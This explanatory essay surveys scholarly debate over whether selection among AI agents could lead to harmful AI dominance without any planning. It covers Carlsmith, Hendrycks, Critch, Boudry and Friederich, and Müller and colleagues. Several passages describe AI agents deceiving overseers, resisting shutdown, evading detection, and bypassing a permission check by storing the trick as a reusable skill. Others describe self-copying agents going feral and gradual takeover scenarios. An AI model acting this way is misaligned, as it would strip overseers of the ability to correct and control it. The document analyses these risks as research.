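# Selection pressure among AI agents as a route to harmful dominance without planning

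## What the power-seeking argument assumes and what natural selection requires

Selection pressure among AI agents is any feature of the agents' surroundings that makes some variants leave more copies than others. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks over many steps, today usually by having a language model decide which code to run, which page to open or which other program to call. Firms exert selection pressure when they copy the agents that sell and retire the rest. Some writers argue that if this selection goes on long enough, systems with traits that help them get copied could become widespread. Even if no system intended it, this could lead to harmful dominance, a state in which AI systems control so many of the resources or decisions people depend on that people cannot reverse it.

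In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich find the idea in the English novelist Samuel Butler, who speculated in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, that machines would one day rule the world. They distinguish it from instrumental convergence, a better-known reason for expecting AI systems to grab power. Staying switched on and having resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system with almost any goal has reason to want both. The best-known careful statement of this argument is a report that Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

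### Carlsmith's three properties and six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) is concerned about systems with three properties. One is advanced capability, meaning that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world when done very well. Examples include scientific research, military strategy, hacking and persuasion.

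Another is agentic planning, which means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The game-playing programs AlphaGo and MuZero count as planners, while thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill do not. The system need not use any particular algorithm, as long as what it does is close enough to planning that an observer can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner. A program that writes out a business plan on request does not qualify unless it chooses its outputs to promote objectives of its own.

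The remaining property is strategic awareness, which means having a model of the world good enough to represent what gaining or keeping power over humans would bring. A system with this property could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use that knowledge in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go.

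Carlsmith calls a system with all three properties an APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware). His argument then runs as follows, each premise assuming the ones before it:

1. By 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
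4. Some deployed APS systems will meet situations in which, because of problems with their objectives, they seek power in unintended and very damaging ways (he suggests over a trillion dollars of damage in total).
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

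He put the chance of all six holding at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

Only the first premise names planning and awareness, which it uses to define APS systems. The premises about incentives, the difficulty of building safe systems and the behavior of deployed systems include them only through the label APS. The last two premises don't use the label and refer instead to "this power-seeking" and "this disempowerment". Read on its own, the final premise doesn't specify whether the disempowerment was caused by an AI system that plans or by something else, such as a plague or a foreign army.

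The definition still matters in premises 3 and 4, where the argument moves from flawed objectives to the pursuit of power. Carlsmith chose these conditions because they make reasoning about the usefulness of power relevant to how a system behaves. Unlike a thermostat, a planner that can represent what more computing power would do for it has a reason to get more. Without planning and awareness, the step from flawed objectives to the pursuit of power needs some other support. Carlsmith grants that one can talk about AI systems that cause catastrophes without mentioning agency or objectives, but he asks why anyone should expect systems to behave like that, and selection is one possible answer.

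He also gives a reason to doubt that harm without power-seeking could get so far. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread. He allows in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses come closer, though they too lack the relevant agency and intelligence. An AI system that does not seek power may do a lot of damage, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it will not fight to keep that power when people step in. He therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem in time. This is a claim about how containment is likely to go, so evidence about things that spread without planning can count for or against it.

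Carlsmith's definition allows a planner to consist of parts that do not plan. In his example, a firm automates its chief executive with several programs: one generates plans, another predicts earnings, another judges whether a panel of humans would find a plan legal and ethical, and another breaks the plan into tasks. Together the programs pursue the firm's long-term profit, though none does so alone. An argument that claims to do without planning therefore has to rule out planning by the combined system as well as by each program.

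### Lewontin's conditions

The usual short definition of natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. The version in Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, has three conditions:

- Variation: individuals in a population differ in their form, workings or behaviour.
- Differential fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
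- Heredity: parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to future generations.

Lewontin wrote that the population will evolve as long as these conditions hold. Later versions loosen the condition on heredity, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith explains why in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). Suppose tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects how many offspring anyone leaves, so the trait has to be inherited but fitness doesn't.

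The conditions for natural selection do not require a mind, and Lewontin's own examples involve none. A population of two bacterial strains will evolve if one divides faster, even in a broth with more food than either can use, so selection does not require competition for scarce resources. Lewontin also describes a simpler case, a set of test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues. The mixture held chemical building blocks, a copying enzyme and RNA for it to copy. Copying errors produced mutants, one of which resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. At those rates, an evenly mixed tube would hold roughly 42,000 mutants for each original molecule after an hour, if the ingredients lasted. Fitness depends on the surroundings, however, and without the chemical both doubled every minute and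 the mutant had no advantage.

Fitness also depends on time, which the phrase "number of offspring" tends to obscure. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that each split into exactly two, one after a day and the other after two days. Individuals of both types have the same number of offspring, but the faster type doubles daily while the slower grows by a factor of about 1.4 (the square root of two). If they start in equal numbers, the faster type outnumbers the slower 32 to 1 after ten days. This matters a good deal for software, which can go through many rounds of copying in the time a slower rival needs for one.

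On Godfrey-Smith's account, engineers' deliberate changes to AI systems do not by themselves rule out natural selection among those systems. Selection can act on variation that is directed or even deliberately improved, though it then explains less of the result. Copying can also be imperfect, as long as offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the population. Nothing important in biological theory depends on the distinction between natural selection and selection by a breeder.

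Selection can also produce behaviour that looks like strategy. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which argues that competition will favour selfish AI, uses the lancet liver fluke as an example. This parasite infects an ant and drives it to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. The fluke does this without a plan. A trait like this is selfish in the sense that it helps its carrier spread at others' expense, and the term implies no motive or awareness.

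The conditions are therefore easy to meet. A population that meets them will change, but how fast and in whose favour depends on what varies, what is inherited and what does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich call the conditions a minimal definition of natural selection, which populations can satisfy to very different degrees. They note that most computer viruses copy themselves at different rates but have no source of mutation, so they are at best a marginal case.

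### Four kinds of AI population

An AI agent can pass on traits through both its weights and its scaffold. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The scaffold is the software and text around the model: its instructions (prompts), stored notes, tools and routines. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction when it describes a self-improving system as hardware, model parameters and persistent "artifacts" such as memory, skills and workflows.

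Biologists distinguish the replicator, which gets copied, from the interactor, which succeeds or fails. *Units and Levels of Selection*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an interactor as an entity that interacts as a whole with its environment in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. A file of weights can be a replicator, but the interactor is the running agent, which customers keep or cancel. Customers can cancel an agent with good weights because its scaffold is clumsy.

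The most familiar population consists of the model versions that a firm trains, runs in many copies and eventually retires. A new version may inherit its predecessor's weights with adjustments. Hendrycks points out that even when developers train from scratch, they reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. The firm does the selecting, influenced by customers and test scores. Evolution also requires later models to resemble the ones the firm kept, so retiring weaker models isn't enough by itself. Godfrey-Smith discusses a population in which one type dies off faster and nobody reproduces, and largely agrees with those who deny that this is evolution by natural selection.

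Selection is far more scattered among the descendants of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. Thousands of developers select, each by deciding which model to build on next. They usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees through 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that related models resemble each other more than unrelated ones do. Models inherit weights from their parents, along with documentation and licence terms. The study also found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent to child, and that support for many languages tends to give way to English only. These findings are good evidence of heredity and variation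 but weaker evidence of selection, because if developers tended to make the same kinds of changes, the same drift would appear even if every model left equally many descendants.

Prompts and notes can form a population while the model's weights stay fixed. They are inherited as text or code, and an automatic scorer, a user, or the agent itself when it looks up what worked last time can select which ones survive. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check, stores the trick as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and uses it in later work. A model then trained on records of that work may learn the same shortcut, which would carry the trait from the scaffold into the weights. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list benchmarks, user engagement, market performance and survival among the possible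 selection pressures. Notes can also pass between unrelated agents, which makes lines of descent hard to trace. Gong and colleagues warn that finding the same fault in several descendants does not prove that one passed it to another, since the same cause may have produced it in all of them.

The last kind is agents that copy themselves. Such a copy can include everything, both weights and scaffold, and no person has to approve it. The environment selects among the copies, since a copy lasts only if a computer will run it and that computer's owner fails to find and delete it. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) says that AI systems have already replicated themselves in tests, but that this is not yet a consequence of evolution. Identical copies would be like computer viruses that never mutate. To evolve, the copies would have to differ in ways that their own copies inherit,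 for instance by rewriting their prompts.

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, defines its title phrase as AI whose components, learning rules or deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. It describes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria of success and decide which systems get copied. In an ecosystem scenario, success depends on what survives and spreads in an open environment, and humans do not control copying. A firm's model versions belong to the breeder scenario, and self-copying agents at large would belong to the ecosystem scenario. Fine-tuned models and shared notes fit neither very neatly, because people, or scorers that people built, make most of the choices, but nobody oversees those choices as a whole. Boudry emphasizes the difference between these scenarios in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), where he argues that selection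 alone does not make AI systems selfish or dangerous, and that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

For differential copying alone to produce dominance, the variants that spread would also have to gather resources or become hard to remove. They would have to keep spreading until people could no longer undo the result, even though no system represented that outcome or worked towards it. Carlsmith's doubt about containment applies here, because people would be facing something that does not resist them on purpose. Selection might also favour planners along the way, in which case planning would re-enter the argument as a result of selection instead of an assumption.

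## The argument that competition among firms favours selfish AI

Systems can spread without harming anyone. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, gives a reason to expect harm from the AI agents that spread most. Firms and armies compete, he argues, and competition rewards agents that put their own spread ahead of people's interests. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

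1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that could otherwise decide which systems survive.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and AI development is not one of the situations in which it produces altruism.
3. The most influential AI agents will therefore tend to be selfish.

He adds that selfish agents more intelligent than people could end human control.

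The argument's premise is that natural selection may dominate AI development, but its conclusion is that the most influential agents will be selfish. The premise supports only the weaker conclusion that they may be selfish. In lecture slides on the same argument, Hendrycks goes further and claims without qualification that advanced AIs will be selfish. He answers that the risk is a matter of degree. AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection, so the open question is how strong the selection will be, and he expects plenty of competition and variation.

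But strong selection isn't always dangerous. Web browsers are one of his examples of evolution outside biology, and Chrome drove out Internet Explorer without putting people in danger. He grants that many things evolve without threatening people, since car designs are not agents and political parties cannot exist without their members. The danger from AI agents therefore has to depend on what they can do and whether they can do it without people.

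The conclusion is easier to reach because selfishness in his sense requires no intent. He applies the word even to an AI system that automates a task and leaves people jobless, which would make a power loom selfish too. A world full of AI systems that are selfish in this sense might be no worse than earlier waves of automation, so the step from selfishness to lost control needs a separate argument.

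### Variation, retention and fitness

Hendrycks expects many different agents because several systems can work in parallel, and because armies, companies and private users want different things. Variety also protects against shared failures, just as planting several strains of a crop keeps one disease from destroying the whole field. These are good reasons for agents to differ in their skills, but his conclusion requires them to differ in how far they serve themselves at people's expense. A firm can sell a legal assistant and a coding assistant that are equally obedient.

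He requires only some similarity between one version and the next for heredity, which he calls retention. The similarity can come from copying, modification or imitation, and change can be rapid as long as each version resembles the one just before it. How much evolution follows depends on how faithfully versions pass on the trait in question. A new model can keep its predecessor's architecture but lose its habit of flattering users if developers train that habit away.

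He lists four traits that could make an agent fitter and so help it spread: being useful, appearing useful, being hard to switch off, and gaining power. An agent can appear useful without being useful because developers train models on human judgements. When the judges are mistaken, training rewards a model for repeating the mistake, and the model learns to tell users what they want to hear. Agents that are hard to switch off can also spread without any wish to survive. If a firm has one agent that is easy to remove and another so entangled in daily operations that removing it would be expensive, the firm is more likely to keep the second. Neither case requires an agent that plans, so these are his best examples of harmful traits that could spread by selection alone.

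Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models have picked up abilities that their developers did not foresee. At each step, developers gave up some understanding of their systems in return for better performance. This supports the claim that developers will give up transparency when they compete, but it does not show that any system spread by harming people, since deep learning spread mainly because it worked better.

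Evolution among AI systems could also be very fast. Hendrycks imagines systems that change themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour and pass through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. Over 80 years, a million generations would mean one every 42 minutes, and a billion, one every two and a half seconds. An agent can rewrite its notes that quickly, but selection also needs time for differences in success to show. If a firm chooses among its agents by quarterly profit, there are only four rounds of selection a year, however often the agents rewrite themselves. Automatic scoring is much faster, though it selects for whatever raises the score. In Hendrycks's story, the fastest evolution comes after AI systems have taken over the design of new ones, so it cannot explain how people lost control.

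### The agent told not to get caught

Much of the argument that competition favours selfish AI relies on an example about side constraints, the limits a user places on how an agent may pursue its goal. A responsible company tells its agent "don't break the law", while a less responsible competitor tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". The competitor's agent can do everything the first agent can, and can also break the law when this looks profitable and safe. Hendrycks concludes that agents with weaker constraints will generally do better, and that companies falling behind will copy successful designs.

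Whether agents that break rules do better than those that don't depends on the odds of being caught. Suppose that breaking a rule earns $100 and the fine is $1,000. If the authorities catch one violation in twenty, the agent gains $50 on average. If they catch one in five, it loses $100. An agent that judged the odds perfectly would break the rule only when it expected to profit, but one that judged them badly could easily do worse than a law-abiding rival. The company using the agent might also lose customers who prefer software they can trust. Being willing to break rules gives an agent more options, but this is an advantage mainly when other people don't know about those options or can't respond to them.

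The example also reintroduces planning, because an agent that deliberately avoids getting caught has to predict who would notice and what they would do. Selection could produce similar behaviour without planning. If a company runs a thousand advertising programs and shuts down those that draw complaints, the survivors will include honest programs and ones whose dishonesty is hard to spot. Hendrycks's successful agents, however, deceive people in order to reach their goals. Those that seek power deliberately manipulate their overseers into giving them more freedom, and those that preserve themselves persuade people that an off-switch makes them less reliable. He says they preserve themselves in order to achieve their goals, which is instrumental convergence again. To explain why people could not contain such agents, he borrows Carlsmith's contrast with nuclear contamination and appeals to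 the agents' ability to anticipate and counter what people do.

In the earlier part of the story, human overseers check an agent's work carefully at first, then stop after months without an error. Companies replace detailed instructions with open-ended ones, and later give agents bank accounts, control over other agents and the power to hire and fire. People make each of these choices under pressure from competitors who are doing the same. The story therefore explains how oversight could lapse without any AI system planning it, but it relies on AI planning to explain why people could not restore it.

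Hendrycks distinguishes selfishness from power-seeking, which selection need not favour. An agent that hoards power may spread less than one that gives resources to its successors, especially if the successors differ slightly, because exact copies would share any fatal weakness. In some situations, an agent would spread its traits most by sacrificing itself for its successors.

### Why altruism might not extend to people

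Evolution has produced altruism too. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed, and in some bacteria that grow in chains, about one cell in ten kills itself to supply the others with nitrogen. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms biologists use to explain such behaviour and argues that they would not protect people from AI systems and some would make matters worse.

Direct reciprocity means helping someone who is likely to return the favour. Indirect reciprocity means helping to earn a reputation that will bring help from others. Both can benefit even a selfish individual, as long as the help it receives is worth more than the help it gives. Hendrycks expects people to have little to offer once AI systems are far more capable than they are, and he compares this to the way people rarely cooperate with ravens. But people, unlike ravens, own the computers that AI systems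 run on and can cancel the contracts. While that remains true, an AI system that treats people badly stands to lose something. The comparison fits a world in which AI systems can already do without people, and the argument has to include an explanation of how the world would reach that point.

Kin selection favours helping relatives, because they are likely to carry the same genes. By the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, a tendency to help can spread when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the number of offspring the recipient gains, and *c* is the number the helper loses. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so a tendency to give up one offspring for a sibling can spread if the sibling gains more than two. The paper reverses the inequality, but Hendrycks states it correctly in his slides, and the error doesn't affect his conclusion. The value of *r* is close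 to zero between people and AI systems, so kinship gives an AI system practically no reason to help a person. It is one between exact copies of an agent, so any help could spread if the recipient gains more than the helper loses. Hendrycks therefore expects AI systems to favour each other over people, and he counts this as selfish even if the systems are generous among themselves. But this can happen only if an agent's success depends on help from its copies. If a firm tests each agent alone and keeps the best, selection won't favour helping a copy.

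Group selection favours cooperation when groups of cooperators outdo groups of selfish individuals. This cooperation tends not to extend to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop and attack outsiders. People would belong to the winning groups only if their membership made those groups stronger, and Hendrycks expects that groups made up entirely of AI systems would eventually do better than groups that include people. Today the competing groups are mostly firms and countries, which still depend on people.

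Hendrycks also considers the hope that more intelligent systems would reason their way to morality. This would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, AI systems act on those truths, and their doing so is good for people. A utilitarian system, which tries to produce as much happiness as possible, might conclude that digital minds use space and energy better than human bodies do. A system that reasons about a fair social contract might exclude people from it, much as people exclude cows from theirs. He grants that all three conditions could hold but thinks it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on them.

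Together, these arguments give good reason not to count on AI developing altruism towards people by itself. They don't settle how much altruism developers can train into their systems, or whether customers will pay for it. Hendrycks separately discusses training incentives, an artificial conscience and institutions as possible remedies.

### Critch's production web

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a related argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined future populations in which minds that never played, or had even lost consciousness, outcompeted minds more like those of people today. He thought only a single decision-making authority for the whole world could reliably steer evolution away from such outcomes.

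The AI researcher Andrew Critch focuses on competition among companies instead. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he tells several versions of a story about a "production web". In one of them, software firms start selling a tool that manages a company's staff and recommends more profitable decisions. Companies that automate their management pull ahead, which pressures the others to follow. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with each other, until together they can operate without anyone outside the web. They switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail.

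Goods become very cheap, so nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

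Critch then changes who does what, but the ending stays the same. In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, the banks automate and keep up, but countries with loose regulation boom, and stricter ones relax their rules or lose influence. He calls a process like this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to continue when disturbed and does not depend on which agents carry out which steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process on course because it removes slower ways of producing things, whoever uses them. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, adds that roles and market structure explain such outcomes better than the choices of particular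 firms do.

This is selection, but it acts mainly on firms and their methods. Rivals copy a successful company's methods, and AI systems spread because they are among those methods. No single system has to plan the result, but the web still involves plenty of planning, since the software that starts it combines language processing with planning. In Critch's fastest version, automated organisations release news selectively to win favourable deals, give homeowners free cars and yachts to head off regulation, and send armed drones to visit national leaders. Those organisations come close to what Carlsmith describes. The slower versions depend less on strategy, but they also end with well-defended facilities, and Critch does not explain who decided to defend them or why.

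Competition can force a firm to produce efficiently without determining what happens to the proceeds. An efficient automated company could still pay its owners, who could spend the money on food and clean water. People lose out only if the companies' software pursues something other than what the owners want, or if the owners give up control to keep up with competitors. Critch's story has some of both. He describes the companies' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters, tuned during an early boom for whatever business practices were productive. Each board might prefer that everyone slowed down, but a board that slows down alone loses business.

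The strength of the competitive pressure depends on how much growth a company gives up to look after people. Suppose two companies start at equal size, and one reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year. If the other spends a hundredth of that growth on human needs, it grows by 9.9%, and its rival takes about 760 years to become twice as large. If it spends half, it grows by 5%, and the rival takes only about 15 years. Human needs could be cheap to meet in a very rich automated economy, but waiting for people to approve every decision might still slow a company's growth substantially. Competition might therefore remove human oversight long before it removed spending on human welfare.

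### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen could not see why Hendrycks found his own argument so compelling. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he objects that the paper has no formal model, although such models are common in evolutionary biology and economics. He thinks someone who puts the probability of doom above 80% should have built one. He also complains that some of the paper's evidence is odd anecdotes, such as one about a dog in Paris that pushed children into the Seine so it could rescue them and earn a steak.

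Cowen wants any model to include two things. First, people will, at least early on, copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Most people don't look for ruthless assistants, and Cowen says he doesn't either. Second, people can offer AI systems contracts. Economists study how a principal, who wants work done, can pay an agent whose effort the principal can't fully observe. If the agent cares about its average payoff but not about risk, the principal can in theory charge it a fixed fee and let it keep everything it earns, so that the agent alone loses money if it slacks off. An agent that dislikes risk will slack off somewhat, but may still do useful work. If AI systems stopped working altogether, people might stop investing in them, which would also be a form of selection.

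The point about contracts only works for AI systems that value what people offer them and can't simply take it. It therefore assumes agents that respond to incentives much as planners do, and has little to say about a program that spreads without wanting anything. The point about pleasing people is harder to answer. Hendrycks does not ignore it entirely, since usefulness heads his list of traits that help an agent spread. He also argues that what people select is mostly whatever keeps them competitive, so that the distinction between artificial and natural selection means little in practice. But if companies compete by pleasing customers, then staying competitive means building what customers want, and that supports Cowen. (The reply that AI is in effect a domesticated species develops the same thought.)

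Hendrycks's better answer is that systems can please people without serving their interests. A flattering assistant may win more users than an honest one, and an agent that cuts legal corners may please its owner at the expense of strangers. To show that such traits would win, a model would need to include how often customers or regulators detect them, how that rate changes over time, what happens to the supplier after detection, and whether the harm falls on the customer or on someone else. Selfish agents might spread faster as people hand more of the checking to AI, or they might cause enough visible damage early that people tighten the checks. Hendrycks and Critch both expect oversight to weaken as competition intensifies, but neither works out whether it would weaken faster than people notice and respond.

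## The objection that AI is domesticated, and the replies

For thousands of years people have decided which dogs, cows and wheat plants reproduce, and the results are mostly tame. Boudry and Friederich think AI development resembles this breeding much more than evolution in the wild. They grant that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions, so natural selection in the minimal sense already acts on them, but they deny that selfish AI follows.

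Boudry and Friederich argue that "natural selection" changes meaning during Hendrycks's argument. At first it covers any population that meets the three conditions, including poodles. Later it has to mean blind selection, in which nobody chooses what survives, because only blind selection reliably produces creatures that fight for food and territory. They agree with Hendrycks that this difference doesn't matter for biological theory, but say that anyone who wants to predict what AI systems will be like has to ask who is selecting them and what the selectors want.

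### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich describe the difference using the idea of a Darwinian space, from Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). Each dimension of the space is one way in which a population can be more or less like a textbook case of evolution. The textbook cases cluster in one corner. Marginal cases lie farther from that corner, such as empires, which grow at different rates but do not clearly reproduce.

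Copying fidelity is one dimension. An advantage disappears within a generation if offspring barely resemble their parents, but perfect copying gives selection no new variation. DNA copying makes about one error in 100,000 letters, which the cell's proofreading and repair reduce to at most about one in ten billion in animals and plants. Computers usually copy model weights without errors, so variation among AI systems has to come mostly from people or programs that change them. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't say whether he expects AI "mutations" to be accidental or deliberate, or small or large.

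Another dimension is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, an imaginary map where each location is a possible design and its height is that design's fitness. On a smooth landscape, small changes to a design make small differences to its fitness, so a lineage can climb in many small steps, while on a rugged one most small changes are disastrous. AI developers understand their systems well enough to redesign large parts at once, so they don't have to climb step by step.

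Horizontal transmission means passing traits between individuals that are not parent and offspring. When a company borrows an idea from a competitor's model, lineages mix, and Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection then becomes less effective. The dimension they care about most is directedness, or how far intelligent agents steer the process. People can steer variation by designing changes, and selection by deciding what to keep. Control over selection matters more, since even random variation will lead to tame dogs if breeders keep only the tame ones.

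Of all these differences between AI development and evolution in the wild, only control over selection gives a reason to expect tamer results. Bacteria often swap genes, for example, which helps antibiotic resistance spread. Deliberate design could make matters worse. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research press release on the work of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, AI systems could pass on acquired improvements and redesign themselves without waiting for lucky mutations. They could therefore evolve much faster than organisms do.

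### Dogs, cats and AI that goes feral

Many dogs are meek and obedient because people killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. Such selection meets Lewontin's conditions as fully as selection in the wild does. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to select AI systems in much the same way, weeding out those that seem deceitful or hungry for power. They point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

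Their test for domestication is whether people control reproduction. By that test, house cats are at best partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. A domesticated system can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced vicious fighting dogs, and an army that selected AI systems for lethality would have domesticated them too. The comparison with dogs therefore supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that selection under human control produces what the people in control reward.

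Competition might push those people to reward the wrong things. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition between companies and countries. Airlines that neglect safety lose passengers and pay damages, and the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They admit that AI has far more uses than either technology, so regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, and that its designers understand much less about how it works. But breeders knew nothing of DNA for most of history and still produced tame animals, although they occasionally produced poisonous potatoes too.

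A clever enough system could also notice what its developers want and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain how the selfishness evolved. For selection to explain it, each generation would have to be a little more selfish than the one before, without developers ever noticing and selecting against it. This is a good reply to the claim that selection creates scheming, but a weaker one to the worry that training produces selfish systems for other reasons and selection then favours the ones that hide it best.

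Boudry and Friederich also define selfishness more narrowly than Hendrycks does. They call an AI system selfish if its own survival is one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. An agent that spreads because removing it would disrupt a business is selfish by Hendrycks's definition but not by theirs. So even if breeding is unlikely to produce a will to survive, agents without one might still cause harm.

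Their reassurance is conditional. If AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision, and the copies varied, the systems would have gone feral and blind selection could take over. After many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect the systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They add that intelligent systems might instead plan their own improvement, so their evolution would not be blind. But people would be no safer, because the systems would be choosing successors by their own standards.

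Breeding often leaves domesticated organisms poorly equipped for life in the wild, but *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, describes how they have returned to it anyway, sometimes to people's great frustration. An AI system that depends on its developer's computers may likewise be badly suited to operating elsewhere, but selection among escaped copies could reduce that handicap.

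### What AI breeders select for

*Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, offers several replies. Its breeder scenario corresponds closely to domestication, and its ecosystem scenario to ferality. Müller and colleagues draw on biology and on decades of experiments with digital evolution, including Tierra, a system in which small programs copy themselves and compete for computer memory and processing time. They doubt that human breeders can keep control of AI for long.

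Farmers have bred animals for traits like fur colour or milk taste, which don't help an animal escape. AI developers, however, select for cognitive capacity, and people control other species largely because people are cleverer. Each improvement therefore narrows the gap in intelligence that human control depends on. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research acknowledges that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, but says that selection for intelligence will make AI systems better at deceiving people and more likely to do it.

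An AI system need not be cleverer than people to harm them, just as the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence. Müller and colleagues also expect an AI system that copies itself efficiently to eventually take resources that people need to survive, because both depend on some of the same ones. That would require no plan or hostility, but the copies would have to keep multiplying for long enough, and the comparison with rabies doesn't show that they would.

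In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes the paper's objections at length and answers each. He says developers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, yet programs that now easily beat every grandmaster are no harder to control than the early ones were. He argues that ability doesn't automatically bring a desire for dominance, and that someone has to program that desire or it has to evolve over thousands of generations of blind selection.

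Chess programs are good evidence that ability alone doesn't make a system want to escape, but much weaker evidence about whether people can control systems with other abilities. A chess program models only the board, so getting better at chess gives it no new way around a password or a human reviewer. The systems that worry Müller and colleagues are getting better at programming and persuasion, which directly affect how people keep control. Boudry's reply addresses what AI systems would want, but not the original objection's other concern, which is what they could do.

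### Many breeders and later stages of selection

Müller and colleagues, as Boudry quotes them, also object that the comparison with breeding assumes central control. With open-weight models, users, hobbyists and competitors all help decide which versions spread. To them this looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Boudry answers that breeding has never been centrally controlled either. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices, often without much thought. Because they wanted different things, dogs evolved in many directions, and he expects the same variety to make it less likely that AI systems will all become selfish.

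Variety can make it more likely that at least one lineage will turn out badly, even though it makes it less likely that all of them will. If 10,000 developers each have an independent one-in-10,000 chance of releasing an agent that goes feral, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 63%. A badly bred agent could also harm more people than a badly bred dog, because it might copy itself. How much this matters depends on whether the agent can spread faster than people remove it.

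Selection also continues after a developer has finished with a model. A company may train a model to be docile, but a social media platform might then promote versions that keep people scrolling, and spammers might keep the versions that get past filters. Müller and colleagues argue that this later selection can bring back selfish traits. Boudry accepts that it may do harm but says that people are still doing the breeding, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. He thinks calling the product selfish adds nothing, since one could equally say that the genes of poodles manipulate people by making poodles fluffy.

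The disagreement is partly about what "selfish" means, but the spammer is a harder case than the poodle. Poodle owners want fluffy dogs and know they are getting them. A spammer wants messages that arrive, and the filter determines which programs succeed, so the spammer may end up with a program that evades detection in ways nobody chose or understands. The people it harms would have no control over its reproduction, even though other people would.

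Boudry also counts the Darwin Gödel Machine as breeding. In this system, coding agents rewrite themselves and the successful versions produce more versions. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem scenario, but Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that determine which versions succeed.

### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry condensed his answers into a commentary that PNAS published in the summer of 2026. Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July that even well-controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems by their behaviour. They call this "phenotypic" testing, after the biological term for an organism's observable traits. Such testing shows only how a system behaves in the situations tested, and they warn that it could miss rare but catastrophic failures.

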